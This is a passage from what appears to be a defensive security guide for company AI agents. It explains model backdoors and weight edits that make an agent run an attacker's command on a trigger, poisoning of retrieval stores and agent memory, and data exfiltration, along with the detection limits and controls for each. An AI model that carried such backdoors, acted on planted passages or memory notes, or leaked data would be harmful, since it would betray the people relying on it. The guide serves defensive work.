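Finally, the company needs an inventory of installed tools to know whether a newly reported attack affects it. The NSA recommends recording each tool's version and known security problems, and scanning the network for MCP servers that staff installed without permission. Microsoft's red team recommends that the inventory include tool descriptions and prompt templates, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Red Team Warns Agentic AI Systems Can Bypass Human Approval Controls*.

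### Admitting a calendar tool

Suppose the company wants its assistant to arrange meetings, and a supplier offers an MCP server that can read calendars and send invitations. The security team could work through this checklist before connecting it:

| Check | What the team finds | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it? | The supplier's website links to one package, but there is another with a similar name | Uses the linked package and checks the supplier's signature |
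| What code will run? | Three of its dependencies have no fixed version | Reviews the code, then pins every version and records the hashes |
| What will the model read? | One argument asks for "recent mail about the meeting" | Has the supplier remove the argument |
| What access does it want? | Calendar, contacts and mail | Grants access to the calendar only |
| What does it add to the assistant's other tools? | Outsiders can send text in invitations, and the assistant can send text out the same way | Treats incoming invitations as untrusted and limits outgoing ones to approved addresses |
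| Does it change with use? | The definitions stay the same after 20 calls and two restarts | Saves a fingerprint and blocks the tool if the definitions change |
| Who is responsible for it? | Nobody yet | Adds it to the inventory with an owner and instructions for removing it |

The request for mail may be innocent, since old messages can help arrange a meeting. Removing the argument and the mail permission protects the company either way, so the team doesn't need to work out the supplier's motives.

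The check on other tools is easy to miss. The company may already limit where the assistant can send mail, but a calendar invitation can carry the same confidential text to an outsider. Without a matching limit on invitations, even a calendar tool that is not malicious would let the assistant bypass the limit on mail.

With these changes, the team could approve the tool. When the supplier releases an update, the team should compare it with the approved version and repeat any checks the update affects. If the supplier offers only a hosted service, the team can't inspect or pin the code, and the service's behavior could change even if its description doesn't. The company could then connect the service to a separate agent that has access only to free and busy times, so there would be no meeting titles or notes to steal.

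## Guarding against poisoned models

A company can vet every tool its agent uses and still run a model that someone has tampered with. Such a model may work normally for months, then send out private mail when a particular name appears in a message. Several controls catch some kinds of tampering, but none can yet show that a model has no backdoor. A company therefore also has to limit what its agent can do in case every check misses one.

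### Four routes into a model

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to suit it to one job. The result is a set of weights, which developers store and distribute as files. An attacker can interfere at each stage:

- Poisoned pretraining data: the attacker publishes documents where a developer will collect them. The taxonomy from NIST (2025) points out that some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy one of the listed domains and replace its content.
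- Poisoned fine-tuning data: the attacker adds examples to the smaller dataset. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of contributing them to an open-source dataset that developers trust.
- Edited weights: the attacker changes some of the model's numbers directly, without needing any influence over its training.
- Unsafe model files: the attacker leaves the weights alone and hides code in the file, which runs when someone loads the model.

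A company's exposure depends on how it gets its model:

| What the company does | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Edited weights | Unsafe files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model from scratch | Its own problem | Its own problem | From an insider or intruder | Only if it loads other people's files |
| Fine-tunes a downloaded model | Inherited | Its own problem, and inherited | Yes | Yes |
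| Only downloads a model | Inherited | Inherited | Yes | Yes |
| Rents a model from a vendor | Inherited | Inherited | Through the vendor | No |

"Inherited" means the supplier may have trained on poisoned data, which the company usually can't inspect. When developers train an agent on recordings of another agent's work, there is also a risk that a web page hijacks the recorded agent and its bad actions become training examples.

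The company assistant runs on a rented model, so the company mostly depends on its vendor. If the company switched to a downloaded model and fine-tuned it on old support tickets, it would face all four routes, and its customers would have written much of the fine-tuning data.

### Why a backdoor matters more in an agent

A backdoored agent can do more harm than a backdoored chatbot because it can act on its output. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that the model only has to produce one short command that downloads and runs the attacker's program, which can then do anything the agent has permission to do. The damage therefore depends on what the agent can access and hardly at all on how much of the model the attacker changed. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, also from Microsoft, warn that both poisoned datasets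 and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

Backdoors also get around controls designed for prompt injection. An injected email has to contain an instruction, which a detector may recognise, but a backdoor's trigger can be a supplier's name in an otherwise ordinary email or a server's name in a tool's output. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes triggers that are concepts rather than fixed text, such as a topic, an author or the codebase a file comes from. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, the year in the prompt determined whether the model wrote secure or insecure code.

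The attacker still has to make the model write commands in the format the agent's program expects for a tool call, because the program treats any other output as text.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share of the training data an attacker controls hardly matters to whether a poisoning attack works. Researchers used to describe poisoning by that share, which made large models look safer because they train on more text.

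Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They intended this backdoor to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

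The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, and a larger model would need more. If 250 documents are enough for a model of any size, an attacker can prepare them without knowing how much other text the developer will use. Larger training sets also give the attacker more places to put these documents.

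The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. So the company couldn't protect its model just by adding more support tickets.

It is less clear how many documents an attacker would need to create a more damaging backdoor than one that produces gibberish. Teaching a model to misuse a tool in a particular situation, for example, may be harder. The models Souly and colleagues tested were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows.

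Other work suggests that these reasons for comfort are weak. AISLE cites a 2025 study that planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. Zeng and colleagues cite 2026 research in which poisoned pretraining data gave agents a backdoor for running commands that survived further training on clean data.

### A sleeper agent made by editing a few neurons

An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need to poison any data. Lazarus, a technique from Zeng and colleagues, uses neurons, small units inside the model that respond to patterns in the text and affect which token comes next. Some neurons have almost no effect on ordinary text. The researchers rewrote a few of these dormant neurons to stay largely inactive until the trigger appears, when each pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated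 the core idea in February 2026 while running Opus 4.5.

Editing seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work in a command line, made it predict the full command in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger. Fitting the edit took only 23 example sessions. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six neurons worked in 51% of sessions after fitting on 23 examples and in 84% after fitting on about 2,400. The attack also worked on Gemma-4-31B-it. The command never appeared in the test sessions without a trigger.

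These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked what the model would write next, so they don't show how often an agent acting freely would complete an attack. The format of tool calls also made the attack harder. When the researchers fitted one edit to work across many agent programs, it produced the intended command 26% and 75% of the time on two programs it had been fitted to, and 40% on a new one. An attacker who publishes a doctored model would often have to guess which program the victim uses.

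Ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal the edit. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Someone who had only an edited version would see a normal score, and even someone who compared it with the original might attribute the four-task difference to chance.

Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not seen the technique in real use. The attacker must be able to alter a model before the victim runs it. An insider at a developer might be able to do this, as can anyone who uploads a modified model to a public hub. People often download versions that a stranger has compressed or fine-tuned, so a modified copy wouldn't look unusual.

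### How well detectors find the edits

Frontier agents can find these edits, as Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports, but they also miss many. Zeng and colleagues tested detection on 114 edited versions of the three models above and 103 clean public models. Every detector had the model's full weights but no clean original for comparison.

| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
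|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, inspecting each model directly | 73% of 114 | 1% of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, inspecting each model directly | 56% of 114 | 2% of 103 |
| Classifier trained on measurements of the neurons | 91% of 35 | 10% of 31 |

In the direct inspections, an agent had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model, with no hint about the trigger or where to look. Astra either flagged a model or reached no verdict, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model is clean. Opus 5.5 declared 143 models clean, but 47 of them had been tampered with.

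The trained classifier caught more. It combines five measurements, two based on how language models had spotted the edits and three on the researchers' knowledge of how they made the edits. But the edited models used for training and testing all came from the same technique and the same three base models. An attacker who tampers with a model in another way might not leave the signs the classifier measures.

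False alarms would also be common. If a company checked 100 models and one had a Lazarus edit, the classifier would probably flag that one and about ten clean ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate or choose another model, not proof of an attack.

Detection should be easier for someone who has a trustworthy original model. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each modified model with the base model its publisher names. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few of them a lot. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

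### When clean data makes the poison work

Testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour can miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data has an effect only after developers mix it with clean data.

In one experiment, researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then repeated the training after adding 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This time the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

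The experiment relies on a known effect in which a model picks up traits from another copy of itself through apparently unrelated text. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists work by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so there is little to link German to the name in particular. Once the model also sees the number task without the name or the trait, the name distinguishes the two kinds of example. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists produced no German, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

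The researchers found the same pattern with harmful behaviour, without relying on that effect. They fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant gaming its task criteria, each with a prompt asking it to do so. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training set. It stayed at 4.5% with an ordinary prompt, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

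These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, whose poison worked in very small amounts regardless of the amount of clean data. Training data can pass a safety screen and still leave a backdoor in the finished model. Clarke and colleagues built their own poisoned datasets and mostly fine-tuned two small language models, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident or in large models. A company should still test the model it trained on the complete mixture, even if it has tested each dataset separately.

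### What a clean result proves

The usual controls address different routes, and some prove less than their names suggest:

| Control | Route it addresses | What a clean result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | All four, indirectly | Who supplied the model and what they say they did to it |
| Hash or signature | Changes to weights, files or datasets after publication | The contents match what the publisher hashed or signed |
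| Safe file format | Unsafe files | Loading the weights shouldn't run hidden code |
| Data filtering | Poisoned pretraining and fine-tuning data | No example matched what the filter looks for |
| Backdoor scanning | Edited weights and backdoors from training | The model lacks the signs this scanner looks for |
| Behavioural tests | Any backdoor in the weights | The model behaved well on the inputs tested |
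| Retraining | Poisoned data and edited weights | At most, that a known trigger no longer works |

A provenance record lists a model's origin, its base model and later changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend official releases that a buyer can trace. A company that rents a model can ask the vendor who can change the weights and how the vendor checks its training data, but the company will usually have to trust the answers.

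A signed record is better, but as with tools, a model signed after it was tampered with will still have a valid signature. The company should check the hash again after installation, since someone could alter the model on the company's servers. The hash also has to cover everything the program loads, including the prompt templates packaged with the model. For training data, NIST recommends that publishers provide hashes and that developers check their downloads against them. This would catch a web page that an attacker replaced after the publisher compiled the dataset, but not one that was already poisoned by then.

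File formats are the easiest problem to fix. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for models, can run code when a program opens the file. The safetensors format stores only the model's weights and some descriptive text, so the company should require it or something similar and refuse any extra code that comes with the model. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights, and a safe format addresses only the first, since a safetensors file can still hold backdoored weights.

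Filtering works best on poisoned data that looks strange. A filter could easily find the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents, but a person reading the number lists in the German experiment would have noticed nothing wrong. NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large collection may be very difficult.

The company can do more with its support tickets because it knows who wrote them. Since the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, it could cap how many tickets it uses from any one customer. It could also replace customers' names with a placeholder. Clarke and colleagues tried removing the names in nine versions of their experiment, and this eliminated the German backdoor in all nine. They suggest standardising features that identify the source of the data, but they have not tested this as a defence. An attacker could also choose a topic as the trigger instead.

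Backdoor scanners have to work without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Microsoft designed one in early 2026 that makes no assumptions about either. According to AI News, it caught 36 of 41 models that had been trained to produce a fixed output, and it reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

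Another kind of detector monitors the model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic built simple classifiers that detected almost perfectly when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The classifiers worked without information about the trigger, but Anthropic tested them on backdoors it had planted itself. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model has to ask its vendor to run them.

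Anyone can run behavioural tests, even on a rented model, but hitting the trigger is difficult. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. A trigger made of two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 100 million ordered pairs. The company can improve its chances by testing triggers an attacker would be likely to choose, such as future dates and the names of its suppliers, customers and servers. It should run these tests in a sandbox with the assistant's real tool formats, and check the tool calls as well as the answers.

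Retraining may not remove a backdoor that a company suspects but can't find. Further training on clean text weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but slowly and at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. NIST notes that other backdoors have survived both fine-tuning and safety training. Removing dormant neurons before retraining might work against Lazarus, but Zeng and colleagues have not shown that it does. If the backdoor came from the company's own fine-tuning data, the company can go back to the original model and train it again without the suspect examples. This is more reliable than training over the backdoor, provided the company has found all the bad data and the original model was clean.

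### Limiting a model that passed every check

NIST advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications that limit the harm an attacker can do by controlling a model's output. Restricting where the company assistant can send mail helps protect against both backdoors and prompt injection.

Some defences against injection are weaker against poisoned models. Training a model to ignore instructions in email does nothing about a backdoor that needs no instruction. CaMeL, the design that fixes the agent's plan in advance, relies on its planner not being backdoored. If an employee's request contained the trigger, a backdoored planner could write the attacker's address into the plan, and a policy that allows any address in the plan would let the email through. A fixed list of permitted recipients, kept outside the model, would still block it.

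The company should therefore start with quick checks that a downloaded model comes from an official source, has matching hashes and uses a safe file format. It can then scan the weights and run its own tests, but clean results aren't a reason to give the assistant wider permissions.

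## Guarding retrieval stores and agent memory against poisoning

An attacker who can't reach the model can still affect a company assistant's answers by getting a document into its retrieval store. A false note in the assistant's memory can affect its answers for months. Filters and voting schemes stop many of these attacks, but they work badly when only one genuine passage contains the right answer. A company therefore depends mostly on controlling who can write to the store and the memory, and on keeping enough records to undo a bad entry.

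### How the search chooses passages

To search by meaning, the program uses a separate model to convert each stored passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings. The program also converts the user's question into an embedding and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an employee asks which account the company uses to pay its paper supplier, and the question's embedding is (0.60, 0.80).

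| Stored passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passage with a false account number | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |
| Genuine payment details | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Expenses policy | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Canteen menu | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

To score the passage with the genuine details, the program multiplies the two first numbers, multiplies the two second numbers, and adds the results: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96. If it retrieves two passages, the model gets both the poisoned one and the genuine one. The score depends only on how similar the texts are, so a false passage can easily score higher than a true one.

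### Two conditions for a successful attack

A poisoned passage works only if the program retrieves it for the attacker's target question and the passage then makes the model give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses a separate part of the passage to meet each condition. The first part is a copy of the target question, which makes the passage's embedding similar to the question's. The second part is a short false account, written by a language model, that supports the wrong answer.

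In the main test, the researchers added five such passages per target question to a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The program retrieved five passages at a time for Google's PaLM 2 model. Testing the two parts separately shows why the attack needs both:

| What the attacker adds | Share of retrieved passages that were poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
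| The false account only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The attacker could not read the store, query the model or examine the search system, but knew the exact question. A larger store gave little protection because a poisoned passage only has to outrank the passages closest to the question. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 5.2 million passages and 91% with 8.8 million.

One feature of the test favoured the attacker: the program retrieved only five passages and the store held five poisoned ones, so the model received almost nothing else. When the program retrieved 50 passages, the attack's success rate on one of the larger stores fell to 41%.

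Ordinary spot checks would probably miss the attack. Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, and the poisoned passages changed none of the answers.

### When one passage is enough

Getting five passages into a store may be difficult. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one passage per question. The passage states that documents giving the correct answer are out of date and that newer data support the attacker's answer. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can often get it by asking the system.

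With one poisoned passage per question, CorruptRAG succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 89% and 52%.

This attack is hard to filter because legitimate documents contain the same kind of claim. When a supplier really changes banks, it writes that its old details are out of date, and the company wants the assistant to accept the change.

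CorruptRAG also shows why a coverage check should list false facts and planted instructions separately, since a control may stop only one of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model as a detector, which caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages. Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text cut the success rate of planted instructions from 78% to 63%, but the rate for one version of CorruptRAG stayed at 94%.

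Limiting the assistant's tools may not help with false facts either. An assistant with no access to payments can still give an employee the wrong account number, and the employee then makes the payment.

### How well the defences work

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on the Wikipedia questions for which Zou and colleagues had reported 97%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the choice of model. The table gives attack success rates for PoisonedRAG and for the version of CorruptRAG that uses a language model to polish its text.

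| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 62% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that looks unnatural to a language model | 60% | 89% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusual embeddings | 61% | 89% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about the passages as it answers | 57% | 62% |
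| AstuteRAG | Compares the passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate passages and combines the results | 31% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | Combines filtering with changes to how the model answers | 5% | 4% |

The two simple filters did almost nothing, because a language model had written the false passages in normal prose. TrustRAG did best, but it answered only about 70% of the targeted questions correctly. It can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In one test where the search retrieved no poisoned passages, the system answered 99% of questions correctly without a defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG.

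A company should also check what a defence relies on. A model can use its own knowledge to reject a false claim about a famous person, but not a false account number for the company's paper supplier, because the real number wasn't in its training data.

Adding more passages with the correct answers to the store helped more than most of the defences. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and then to 3% with a larger addition. CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. In the original store, the search found only one correct passage for most questions, which left plenty of room for poisoned ones.

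So the facts most at risk are those that appear in only one document. The company could write several versions of each, but for bank details it is better for the assistant to look up the supplier's number in the accounting system, where only the finance team can change it, and never search the document store for it.

### Results on newer models

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested a filter that looks for groups of passages instead of judging each one alone. Poisoned passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other closely. In 862 of 900 test cases, the researchers' software put all the retrieved poison into a single group. GuardRAG works in four steps:

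1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five.
2. It removes near-copies.
3. It sorts the remaining passages into groups by similarity.
4. It removes the most suspicious group of three or more, favouring large, tight groups that closely match the question.

With GuardRAG and five poisoned passages per question, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0% to 13% of the time, depending on the attack and the store. These figures measure GPT-5 and the filter together, so the low rates may be partly due to the model. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded against GPT-4o in 23% to 40% of attempts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

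An attacker who knows about GuardRAG can weaken it by making the poisoned passages less alike. In a test on the older Llama-2-13B, such an attack succeeded 23% of the time with GuardRAG, compared with 77% without it. GuardRAG also ignores groups of fewer than three passages, so it is unlikely to stop a single CorruptRAG passage.

Genuine documents can also look like a coordinated attack. When Jiao and colleagues added correct passages that repeated the same information in different words, GuardRAG removed many of them, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. A company store with many overlapping policies and old drafts could regularly have this problem.

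Some systems use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. The title of *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) suggests that attackers can also design poisoned passages to get past this step.

### Answering from each passage and voting

RobustRAG is meant to stop a few poisoned passages from influencing how the model reads the good ones. It gives the model each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

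Suppose the program retrieves ten passages and each supports one answer. If three are poisoned and the other seven support the correct answer, the correct answer wins seven to three. If six are poisoned, the attacker's answer wins six to four.

Genuine passages may disagree or contain no answer, so the full rule depends on the correct answer's lead among them. An attacker with three passages can add at most three votes to the second most popular answer, so the correct answer is safe if it leads that answer by more than three. If one of the seven genuine passages gives no answer and the other six split five to one in favor of the correct answer, the attacker can only narrow the vote to five to four. If those six split four to two, the attacker's three votes make the wrong answer win five to four.

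Counting votes is harder when answers are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG, described by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, therefore extracts keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword once per answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and prompts the model to answer again from the remaining keywords alone. The paper also presents a second method for longer answers, which combines the model's predictions one token at a time.

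The limited number of votes lets the researchers work out every set of keywords an attacker could produce. If the model answers correctly with every set, the answer is guaranteed to be correct whatever the poisoned passages contain. On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system, and could guarantee 38%. Its other correct answers might survive an attack, but this isn't guaranteed. The evaluation focused on cases with one poisoned passage in ten.

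The loss of accuracy varies. Xiang and colleagues found none on the news questions, while Zhang, Xin and colleagues found a drop from 99% to 84% in the test without retrieved poison. RobustRAG also needs about ten model calls per question instead of one, and it may fail when an answer requires combining two passages. Putting passages into small groups can reduce both problems, but it leaves fewer votes and gives each poisoned passage more influence.

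Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG against larger numbers of poisoned passages. On Llama-2-13B, attacks succeeded 20% to 33% of the time with three poisoned passages among ten candidates, and 62% to 76% with five. On GPT-4o, RobustRAG hardly helped even with three, as attacks succeeded 24% to 30% of the time with it and 22% to 32% without it.

Voting can fall short partly because many retrieved passages don't answer the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. If ten passages are retrieved and only one genuine passage gives the supplier's account number, two poisoned ones can outvote it because the other seven are irrelevant.

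Voting suits questions that many independent documents answer. The company should also run the separate model calls without tools. Otherwise, a planted instruction in one passage could make the assistant send an email before the vote takes place.

### How memory makes an attack last

An injection that works 2% of the time affects about one session in 50 if the agent has no memory, but if the injection saves a note to memory, one success can affect every later session in which the program retrieves that note. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes it save a note that a certain supplier is the most reliable. When the employee asks weeks later which supplier to choose, the program puts the note into the context, and the model treats it as something the employee wanted it to remember.

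Attackers can get into memory in several ways, and the access they need differs a lot:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What has to happen later |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | The ability to add entries, and knowledge of the store's contents and the search model's parameters | A request contains the attacker's trigger |
| MINJA | An ordinary user account on an agent whose users share a memory | Another user asks about the subject the attacker chose |
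| Promotional links | A user who clicks | The user asks for a recommendation |

AgentPoison targets agents that store earlier requests with their solutions and retrieve similar ones as examples. A false example can lead the agent to make a particular tool call. Zhang, Xin and colleagues confirmed that such agents are highly vulnerable, and that PoisonedRAG works against them with few changes. They also adapted AgentPoison to make a question-answering system refuse requests. The adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time on the original Wikipedia questions, but only 5% of the time after they added more correct passages.

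AgentPoison requires a lot of access. An outsider would rarely know what is in the company's store, though an employee might. MINJA is easier to attempt because the attacker only has to send requests. These lead the agent itself to save misleading records, which it later retrieves for another user. Giving each user a separate memory blocks this route.

Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence assistants' memories. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the cases involved real businesses promoting themselves, and free tools made the links easy to create.

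Microsoft counted attempts, so the number of assistants that saved the notes is unknown. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Still, the same method could plant content more harmful than advertisements.

These links also get around the common defence of marking web pages and emails as untrusted. The prompt arrives in the box where the user types, so a program using that defence would treat it as the user's own request. The program should show any prompt that came from a link and wait for the user to send it. It should also ask before saving a note from such a prompt.

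### Controls on the store and the memory

The evidence above covers filtering and voting better than it covers basic access control, so the assessments in this table are partly judgements based on how the attacks work.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Outsiders and most employees adding text directly | A trusted employee who files a bad document |
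| Source labels | Text from a weak source answering an important question | False text from a trusted source |
| Content filters | Many planted instructions and some coordinated poison | A single plausible false fact |
| Duplicate checks | Repeated copies of one passage | Reworded copies |
| Memory review | Notes the user recognises as wrong | Notes that look like normal preferences |
| Memory expiry | Damage from old notes | Damage before the expiry date |

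Limiting write permissions comes first because it helps against false facts as well as malicious instructions. The company should find out who can add files to every folder that feeds the store, including folders shared with suppliers. It can hold outside documents in a separate area until someone who knows the subject has checked them. That check might catch the supplier handbook, although a busy reviewer could still miss one false paragraph.

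A source label records where a passage came from, who added it and when. The upload system should create the label, since an attacker can write "approved by finance" in the document itself. The label is most useful when ordinary software acts on it, for example by searching only the finance team's documents when someone asks about payments. If the software only shows the label to the model, the model may trust a persuasive passage despite its label.

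Exact duplicate checks are easy to run but weak. Zou and colleagues removed every passage that was identical to another, and the attack succeeded just as often because each poisoned passage had different wording. Looser checks catch more, but they carry the same risk to genuine documents that GuardRAG's tests revealed.

The safest design for memory is to save only what the user has asked the assistant to remember. If the assistant saves notes automatically, the program should record the text each note came from and block notes that come from web pages, emails or retrieved passages. Damianakis and Psounis regard memory poisoning as a new way to deliver familiar kinds of injection, so controls that stop an injection in an email can also keep it out of memory.

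Microsoft recommends that users check their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This works for an obvious advertisement, but users may not recognise a harmful memory among dozens of ordinary ones. Showing users each memory when the assistant saves it would help, as long as this doesn't happen so often that they stop reading.

Expiry limits how long an undetected poisoned note can do harm. A company might delete automatic notes after 30 days and keep those the user has confirmed. The program should count the 30 days from the date of the original source. Otherwise, a poisoned note could avoid expiry by getting the assistant to save a new copy of the note every few weeks.

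### Cleaning a poisoned store

Suppose the finance team discovers in June that the assistant has been giving employees a false account number for the paper supplier. Deleting one passage may not be enough, because there could be other copies, and the assistant may have repeated the number in notes and emails. The company could proceed as follows:

1. **Contain the problem.** Stop the assistant from answering payment questions and pause all additions to the store and memory. Save copies of both, along with the logs, before changing anything. Warn the finance team at once so that nobody makes another payment.

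2. **Trace the false answer.** Find the log entry for a bad answer and list the passages and notes the model received. Then ask the question again with each one alone. Removing one passage at a time could mislead the team, because several poisoned passages may support the same answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to automate this kind of search by measuring how much individual tokens influenced the answer.

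3. **Look for related entries.** Search for other passages with the false account number, the same author or the same upload date. For memory, find every note the assistant saved after it first read the poisoned text. If the attack may have come through a link, Microsoft suggests searching mail and chat for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

4. **Remove the entries and their originals.** Delete the document from the folder as well as from the store, or the next update will bring it back. Clear any saved answers and summaries that contain the false number. Close the route the attacker used, for example by removing an outsider's access to a shared folder.

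5. **Rebuild from a clean point.** Restore a copy of the store from before the first poisoned document arrived, then add later documents after checking them. If there is no such copy, build a new store from sources the company trusts. Restore the memory in the same way, and tell users that the assistant has lost some of their notes.

6. **Test the result.** Ask the original question in several different ways and check which passages the program retrieves, as well as whether the answer is correct. A correct answer could hide a poisoned passage that the model happened to ignore this time. Confirm too that the genuine payment details are still in the store.

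7. **Check what the assistant has already done.** List every session in which it received a poisoned passage or a note based on one. Review the emails it sent, the tickets it opened and any documents it wrote, then correct them and tell the people who relied on them. Finance should check each payment made to the false account and contact the bank. If an employee saved one of the assistant's summaries in the company folder, remove that as well, because it could poison the new store.

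Steps 2 and 7 depend on records the company must start keeping before an attack. For each answer, the company should log which passages and notes the model received, and which version of each. Without these records, the company can rerun old questions against the saved copy of the store, but it can't be sure that the search returned the same passages in April.

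## Blocking data exfiltration through agents

A company can't take back mail that has already reached an attacker, even if it deletes the poisoned passage from its store. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, read text the attacker has planted and have a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. The way out is usually the easiest to restrict, but data can leave through an image, a search query or a website the company trusts.

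### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives this combination its name. The three conditions are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The company assistant meets all three, because it can search the mailbox, read email from anyone and send mail. Removing any one would have stopped the supplier handbook attack:

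| What the company removes | Why the attack fails | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | There is no mail about prices to find | Search mail or answer from company documents |
| Untrusted content | The handbook never reaches the model | Summarise mail from suppliers and customers, or read the web |
| Outward communication | The assistant finds the mail but can't send it out | Reply to outsiders without an employee's help |

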